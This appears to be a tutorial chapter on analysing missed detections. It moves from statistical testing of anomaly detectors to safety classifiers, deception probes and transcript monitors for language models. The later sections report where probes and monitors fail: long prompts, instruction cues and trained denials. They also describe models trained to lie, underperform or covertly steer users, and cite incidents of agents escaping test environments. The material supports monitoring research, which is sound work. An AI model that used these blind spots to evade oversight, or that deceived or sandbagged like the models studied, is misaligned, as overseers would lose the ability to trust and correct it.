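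The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the anomalies on which the two detectors disagree. Let b be the number newly missed and c the number newly caught. If retraining had no effect on recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. It is 41.1 for A, 14.0 for the other types together, and 3.57 for all 650 anomalies. When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as in the table.

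Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement in A or for the damage elsewhere, but it could explain the improvement in the total, because the two changes partly cancel.

### What the test can miss

With six types, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 6, or 0.0083. The p-value for type G is below this limit and those for D, E and F are above it, but retraining may still have harmed those three. For type D, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 11. The operator would need about 340 type D anomalies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point loss at the ordinary 0.05 limit, if the original and retrained detectors disagree as often as they do here. A type with seven or fewer anomalies can never have a p-value below the Bonferroni limit, since even seven new misses and no new catches give 0.016.

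A small test set is more likely to confirm a fix than to reveal damage to other types. With a third as many anomalies in the same proportions, type A would have about 17 new catches and 1 new miss, which is still very strong evidence of improvement. The other types would have about 5 new catches and 14 new misses, with a p-value of 0.06. An engineer who used a strict 0.05 cutoff would report that retraining fixed type A with no significant side effects.

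The operator should therefore decide before retraining how large a loss it will accept on any one type, and treat a wide interval as a reason to collect more anomalies. In this example, the loss on G is enough reason not to replace the old detector yet. The operator could add examples of G to the training data and retest with new ones, or run both detectors together.

McNemar's test also compares two particular networks, not two ways of training them, so it doesn't replace repeating the training a few times.

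### Regression tests by slice

In software engineering, a regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A single failed test usually means there is a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that this rule doesn't suit machine learning, where almost every update breaks some predictions. They used five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language models, now long out of date, to detect toxic comments, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, at least one correct prediction became wrong.

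In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, 90% of the new errors were missed toxic discussions, though toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set. Across both datasets, 63.8% of the new errors occurred where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so most were not close calls. Ma and colleagues conclude that engineers should test slices of the data, and that a test should fail only when a slice's result changes by more than a set amount.

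When each test is expensive, engineers may also want to know which slices to test first. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, studied this for an AI agent that repairs software, using 500 reported issues from a standard benchmark. Their method, CASPER, works in two stages:

1. It groups the issues into slices of 5 to 19, using ten measurements of how the old version of the agent worked on each issue, such as the share of its steps spent on testing. An evolutionary search looks for slices whose members are similar and where the old version nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.
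2. It runs the new version on one to four issues from each slice. From the change in the failure rate and in the agent's behaviour, it predicts which slices got worse and ranks them for closer inspection.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on four updates. They plotted the share of harmed slices found against the share of slices inspected, and compared the area under this curve with the area obtained by inspecting slices in random order.

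| Update | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Slices that got worse | Gain over random order, 1 issue per slice | Gain over random order, 4 issues per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% | 37% |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% | 46% |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% | 43% |
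| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% | 44% |

Three of the updates improved the agent overall, but all three made some slices worse. The counts of worse slices probably overstate the harm, because Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures, even one extra failure in a slice of five. The search also tends to select slices where the old version nearly always succeeded, which can get worse but have little room to improve. The gains over random order may be a little high too, because they are for the best of 12 variants of the method. The larger gains require running four issues from each of 52 slices, or 208 of the 500.

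A detector can usually score 650 stored anomalies in seconds, so the operator in the example can run all its tests. Ranking slices would be more useful for deciding which ones should get the few labels available, for example when the operator needs more anomalies of types D, E and F to tell whether the detector got worse at catching them.

### How a test set wears out

If we study the 30 misses remaining in A after the retest and collect more training data like them, the test set is no longer independent of the detector, even though no test example entered the training data. The next detector will do better on those 30, but perhaps not on other anomalies with attribute A. Its miss rate on the same test set might fall from 20% to 10% while its miss rate on new anomalies is still 17%.

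Using a test set only to check individual attributes can be enough to inflate a classifier's score on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with examples that had 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and in a test set of 10,000 examples. A classifier built from the 500 most strongly correlated of these scored over 63% on that test set.

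Repeated testing makes a small test set unreliable sooner than a large one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a known worst-case result for two-class problems. Somebody who learns the accuracy of k classifiers on n examples can build one whose measured accuracy is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For ten rounds of testing, √(k/n) is 0.12 with 650 anomalies and 0.45 with a slice of 50. These values are not predictions, since the formula leaves out a constant and assumes a deliberate attempt to exploit the test. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the possible error is smaller when there are many classes, and suggest this is why ImageNet has remained useful for so long. This doesn't help a detector, which has only two classes.

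One remedy is to reveal less about the test results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, testing each on the same 100 cases. Without correction for repeated testing, the developer got at least one worse model approved 75% of the time. By the end, the approved model's AUROC appeared to have risen by at least 2 points on the test set, but its true AUROC had fallen by 2.5 points on average. An honest developer would do less damage, because this one was trying to exploit the test set.

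Feng and colleagues recommend telling the developer only whether each change passed or failed, and correcting for the number of tests. A simple Bonferroni correction is very strict because it covers every test the developer might reach, and each result can lead to a different next proposal. With 15 changes, there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good changes, this correction approved an average of two changes. Their best method approved 5.5 because it reuses an approved change's share of the permitted error in later tests and accounts for the similarity between successive models.

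Engineers need results for every slice to choose the next round's data, which conflicts with releasing only a pass or fail. The practical solution is to use two test sets, one that engineers can study in as much detail as they like and another that someone else keeps, reporting only whether each slice passed. Röchner and colleagues want anomaly detection research to work similarly, with public normal data and private anomalies.

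The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round, turning the one just used into a validation set. An operator who regularly records new anomalies can do this by testing each new detector on the anomalies recorded since the last round, and only then using those anomalies for study and training.

### Types of anomaly the detector has never seen

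A held-back anomaly of type G tests whether the detector recognizes more examples of G, but not whether it would catch a type that nobody has labelled. To estimate that, an engineer can leave out one type at a time, train a detector on the remaining data, and measure its recall on the omitted type. With six types, this means training six detectors. If the engineer used labelled anomalies to choose settings, they have to choose the settings again for each detector, without the omitted type.

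Suppose the six results are 55%, 88%, 80%, 83%, 85% and 71%. The average is 77%, but with only six types, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 90%. Collecting more anomalies of the same types would hardly narrow it. The average is most useful when compared with that of a detector trained only on normal data. If that detector averaged 83% on the same types, training with the labels might be making new types harder to catch.

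Very similar anomaly types should be held out of training together. After training on shirts, Ye and colleagues' detector also caught pullovers, so holding out only pullovers would overstate how well it catches new types. Even with careful grouping, the estimate assumes that future types will resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble one another. That may be optimistic, because the known types are only those that people have managed to find.

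CASPER gives an idea, though in a different task, of how much testing on data similar to the training data can inflate a score. It includes a classifier that predicts which slices an update has harmed. The classifier's AUROC was 90% to 96% when it was trained and tested on slices from the same update, but 78% to 89% when it was tested on an update left out of training.

### Running both detectors on live traffic

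The stored anomalies may no longer resemble current ones, so the last step is to compare the detectors on live traffic. McNemar's test uses only the events on which the two detectors disagree, so reviewers don't have to label all the traffic. They already check everything the new detector flags. If the old one keeps running in the background, they only have to check the events that it alone flags as well.

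On the figures above, the illustrative detectors would disagree on about 173 anomalies a day, with 102 newly caught and 71 newly missed. If each raises 9,200 false alarms and they share 6,000 of them, the old detector would flag about 3,270 events that the new one doesn't. Checking all of these would reveal the 71 new misses, about one per 46 checks. One day of data would also give a p-value of about 0.02 for the improvement in total recall.

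Finding anomalies that both the old and new detectors miss still requires auditing a random sample of the events that neither flagged. An audit done before the retraining can't replace this one, because the new detector leaves different events unflagged.

### When to stop

The operator could repeat this cycle indefinitely, but there are three good reasons to stop.

One reason to stop targeted collection is that the remaining misses show no confirmed pattern. If the engineer has tested a list of attributes on fresh anomalies and none passes, there is no known slice to target, and collecting more targeted data is guesswork. With only a few dozen misses, though, the test can easily fail to detect a real pattern, so the operator should keep recording misses and look again when it has more.

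Another reason to stop retraining is that new labels have stopped helping. Suppose the learning curve predicts that 100 more examples of A would lower its miss rate from 20% to 18%. That is three fewer misses in a test set of 150, too few to distinguish from chance. The operator should decide beforehand how much improvement would justify another round, and stop if two rounds in a row achieve less than that on fresh anomalies.

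The last is that the features can't separate the remaining misses from normal inputs, which the oracle test can show. More rounds with the same features will then mostly replace one type of miss with another. The operator needs a detector with different features, or a new measurement if experts can't tell the cases apart either.

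## Missed detections in safety classifiers and monitors for language models

Companies that run language models use detectors to look for harmful requests from users and for harmful or deceptive behaviour by the models themselves. The anomalies are then harmful or deceptive texts, and a miss is one that the detector passes as harmless. Three kinds of detector are common:

- A text classifier reads a message and scores how likely it is to be harmful.
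- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the features a language model computes while it processes or writes text.
- A transcript monitor is a language model that reads a record of what another model did and scores how suspicious it looks.

Unlike anomaly detectors that learn only from normal data, text classifiers and probes train on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. They therefore don't flag a request just for being unusual, but they can miss kinds of harm that their training data lacks. A transcript monitor usually works from written instructions instead. Its misses depend on what those instructions describe, what the transcript includes and how well the monitoring model understands it.

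### Functional tests for text classifiers

A functional test is a set of short inputs with known labels that checks one specific ability. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 of these tests for hate speech classifiers, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and the other eleven contain harmless text that closely resembles it, often differing by only a word or two. Five annotators checked each case, and 3,728 cases remained after the researchers removed the doubtful ones.

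The tests covered two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two copies of BERT, a general-purpose language model, each trained on a different collection of tweets. The table shows the share of cases each classifier got right, which for hateful text is its recall.

| Test | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: direct threats | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
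| Hateful: slurs | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Hateful: spaces added between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Harmless: hateful statements negated | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely too much on keywords. This explains why Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged nearly every sentence that rejected a hateful idea. SiftNinja had a different problem, which was that its misses were deep. The researchers counted even its "mild" rating as a flag, so they had no lower threshold to try. Perspective gives a percentage, and they set the cut-off at 50%, so some of its misses may have been just below the threshold.

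The two BERT classifiers had similar F1 scores on held-out tweets from their own collections (0.71 and 0.70), but they had different weaknesses. On test cases that differed only in the group they named, the first classified 35% correctly for women and 69% to 74% for every other group. The second classified only 37% correctly for disabled people. Both used the same network, so the training data is the likely cause of the difference.

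Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the failed tests, but warn that this could introduce new biases. They did not retrain the classifiers, so their results indicate which data to collect but don't measure its effect. Active slice discovery, described earlier, could help find real comments that fit a failed test. An engineer who writes new examples should keep whole sentence templates out of training. Most of the test cases come from 460 templates, and a classifier that has learned a template can pass the test without recognizing the same idea in other words.

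Passing a functional test shows only that a classifier lacks the particular weakness being tested. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, with 27 tests per language (25 for Mandarin). It leaves out slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. These were among the hardest cases in English, where no classifier got more than 40% of them right. The multilingual tests therefore can't detect this problem in the languages that do have reclaimed slurs.

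### Misses by length and format

Google DeepMind builds detectors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts sent to Gemini, its language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) break down the detectors' misses by the length and format of the request. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. They also tested Gemini models that read the prompt as text and classified it by following written instructions.

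| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
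| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. It multiplies the activations xⱼ at each token (a word or part of a word) by learned weights w, then takes the mean over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w · xⱼ.

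Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt and flags any average above zero. If harmful tokens score 10 and other tokens score −1, a 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 4.5 and is flagged. A 100,000-token prompt with the same 50 harmful tokens averages −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe gives more weight to some tokens than others, but in a prompt this long the other tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

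Using the highest token scores instead of an average fixes this but raises false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to contain a stray high score. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token that scores 8 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.1, so the probe does not flag it, while ten harmful tokens in a row still average 10.

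Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in memory. Neither change helped much with multi-turn attacks, where the user's intention becomes clear only over several messages. Both probes missed more than a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage requires varied training data as well as a better architecture.

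Some of the standard attention probe's misses may have been due to its threshold, which was set using only short prompts. The probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more attacks with few extra false alarms. The headline metric also did not reflect most of the failure, because Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. By this measure, the error was 3.5% for the standard attention probe and 2.6% for the selected probe, though the standard probe missed 29 times as many long attacks.

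They also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the uncertainty was large. Flash can correct the probe's misses when their scores are middling, but an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches Flash.

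### Deception probes that respond to the wrong thing

A probe can also be trained to detect lies in a model's own answers. Several recent studies test a design that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published in 2025. The model receives an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to identify from the model's activations which instruction it received. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't use its wording to distinguish them.

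In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this design on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model. They then replaced the general instructions with ones about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and trained a new probe for each.

| Test set | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, best specialized probe |
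|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 37.4% | 69.7% |
| Deliberately poor performance on a test | 51.8% | 65.7% |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 56.5% | 72.7% |
| Disinformation | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| A game that requires convincing lies | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The average AUROC over all ten sets was 68.9% for the original probe, 72.1% for the best single replacement and 79.7% for the best specialized probe on each set. The last figure overestimates real performance because the researchers chose each probe after seeing which did best on that set. In a fairer test with generated examples of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases but ranked among the top three probes in only 8. Specialization helps, but less reliably than the 11-point average gain suggests.

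In what amounts to the oracle test, probes trained on part of each test set had an AUROC of at least 99.3% on the rest for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in those nine sets, and the original probe's failures come mainly from how it learned to use that information. Some of the information may be incidental to lying, though.

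In the test on known facts, the original probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. For example, it flagged a truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* provides more direct evidence of this problem. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the false answers with true ones the same models gave as ordinary assistants. Most earlier probes could separate the two, but the instructions also differed, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore retested the probes with both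 answers placed after the same character instructions.

They also built a test in which the true answer breaks a rule. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which follows the rule but is false. The table shows AUROC for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same character instructions | True answer breaks a rule |
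|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 86.2% | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied information | 90.6% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple true and false statements | 89.9% | 88.5% | 10.5% |
| Simple statements, plus questions where the instructions demand a false answer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The first four probes had learned in part to recognize whether an answer follows instructions, because true answers usually followed them in the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe to break this link. Its training data resembles that of the probe above it, but adds one more topic and questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer. The researchers found a pattern in the errors, traced it to the training data and collected examples that corrected it, completing the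 cycle that HateCheck leaves unfinished.

The perfect score in the last column is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the new training data so that a probe trained on it would pass that kind of test. The improvement on the characters is stronger evidence, since none of them appeared in training. But other misleading cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all their tests for misleading cues, yet its AUROC with the same character instructions was only 17.1%.

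It's also unclear whether a detector should flag these characters. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can harm users whatever the reason for it. A developer who wants to catch only intentional deception might treat the same flags as false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, fault the original probe for flagging harmless fiction.

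Writing style is another possible shortcut. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding training examples in four other styles helped, even with styles the probes had not seen. The paper also found that one kind of probe detected whether the model was under instructions to deceive, not whether it had done so.

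### Instructed lies and trained lies

Most of the lies in these experiments come from models that researchers told to lie or play a role. A model that learned during training to conceal something may behave differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this in *Did you lie?* by training 13 versions of two language models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version believes the user is female. It uses feminine word forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but it tells the user that it doesn't know their gender.

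The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector accepts, so guessing gives 50%. The Apollo probe is the design described above. The second detector is a probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?" The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

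| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was barely better than guessing, but its AUROC was 75%, meaning it usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set it to flag 1% of ordinary answers to everyday instructions, and it didn't suit these conversations.

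They found another threshold problem when they reproduced Apollo Research's original result, a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the detector flags whole answers by their average score. Correcting this lowered recall to 73.2%. The probe hadn't changed, so the original threshold must have been flagging more than 1% of honest answers.

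To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models written instructions to hide their beliefs about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly on these instructed lies, so the kind of lie caused their poor performance. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 85% on them, which suggests that training caused its drop.

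Some apparent misses may be labeling errors. A model that denies knowing the user's gender is lying only if it has some belief about it, and it may have learned to give the denial without holding any such belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they seemed to deny. In one family, a model meant to believe that the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. Their own models used the intended gender in 60% of such cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other.

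### More training data for probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to improve probes by training them on a much larger and more varied set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts include a false statement that the transcript itself contradicts. They tested the probes on AI agents, which use software tools to complete a task over many steps. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task.

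On 14 such scenarios, results improved steadily as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. Every smaller set drew equally from all 28 sources, so this shows that more examples help but doesn't test whether more kinds of deception would. Probe design also affected results on some models. On Kimi K3, a large open model, probes that read many tokens and layers together had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 89% for a linear probe.

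Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the hidden behaviours from *Did you lie?*, plus one of their own. Their main probe had a median AUROC of 90.8%, apparently a large improvement, but comparing the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial gave 91.3% without a trained probe. The larger training set therefore may not explain the improvement, and the choice of questions and answers may have mattered more.

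The probe did worst on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, with an AUROC of 63%. The AUROC rose to 93% after the researchers put an example of this behaviour in the conversation. They argue that the model may not have known about its hidden goal until then, so its denials were not really lies. This is plausible, and they cite supporting evidence from a separate tool for interpreting activations. But the explanation would also mean that the probe's low score was not a failure to detect lies, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the probe's scores.

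Their own trained model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional supplier, and denied doing so, when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false positive rate of 2%. For users identified as free customers, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably have found nothing.

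### Transcript monitors

A transcript monitor can use evidence that a probe trained on false statements may not recognize, such as a command that deletes a log. Its detections depend on how much of the record it is given. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the subject's written reasoning as well as its answers had a balanced accuracy of 82% on trained lies, far above the other detectors. The comparison favours this model because the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

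Hollinsworth and colleagues instead gave their monitors the agent's actions without its reasoning. On the 14 scenarios, the best monitor had an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 98.7% for the best probe. The gap was much larger at a usable threshold, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful stage of the task than a monitor built on Kimi K3. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning might have done better.

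Two details of this test probably made all the detectors perform better than they would in practice. The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, which an operator can't do in advance. In a second, longer set of tasks, they asked the agent specifically whether it had worked towards a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms. An operator who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding can't choose such a precise question.

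Some monitors failed because they never evaluated the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the monitors they ran through commercial services did worse than the best open models because the services blocked too many requests. An error analysis should record these cases separately, since neither a lower threshold nor more training data would fix them. It should do the same for activity that no monitor covers. The researchers cite several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments or broke into outside organizations' systems, and suggest that cost may explain why monitoring was inadequate.

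OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. After each session, a monitor using GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agent's tool use and reasoning, then sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Reviewing these cases can reveal false alarms, but it leads to verification bias unless someone also reads a sample of the sessions that the monitor passed.

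### Measuring recall with few real cases

Developers learn even less from random audits here than in the earlier examples, because serious misbehaviour seems to be much rarer. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent transcripts a week, flags 10,000 and misses five serious cases. Reviewers would find, on average, one of those five for about every 198,000 unflagged transcripts they read.

Developers therefore measure recall mostly on staged cases, which may differ from real ones in ways that inflate the result. If every staged liar has instructions to lie, a probe can score well by detecting the instructions rather than the lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly controlled for this by labeling an agent's steps as harmless until it began the side task. The agent already had its secret instructions by then, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms on those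 earlier steps.

Staged lies are also harder to label than staged frauds or scratched parts, because researchers must show that the model believes something other than what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, so recall on it may overstate recall on lies that no method can yet expose.

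A developer can still find out how much a detector depends on the way its test cases were staged. If the training data contains only lies that models were instructed to tell, the test should also include lies told under pressure and lies that models learned to tell in training, with recall reported separately for each kind. The harmless examples should come from the same models and settings as the harmful ones.
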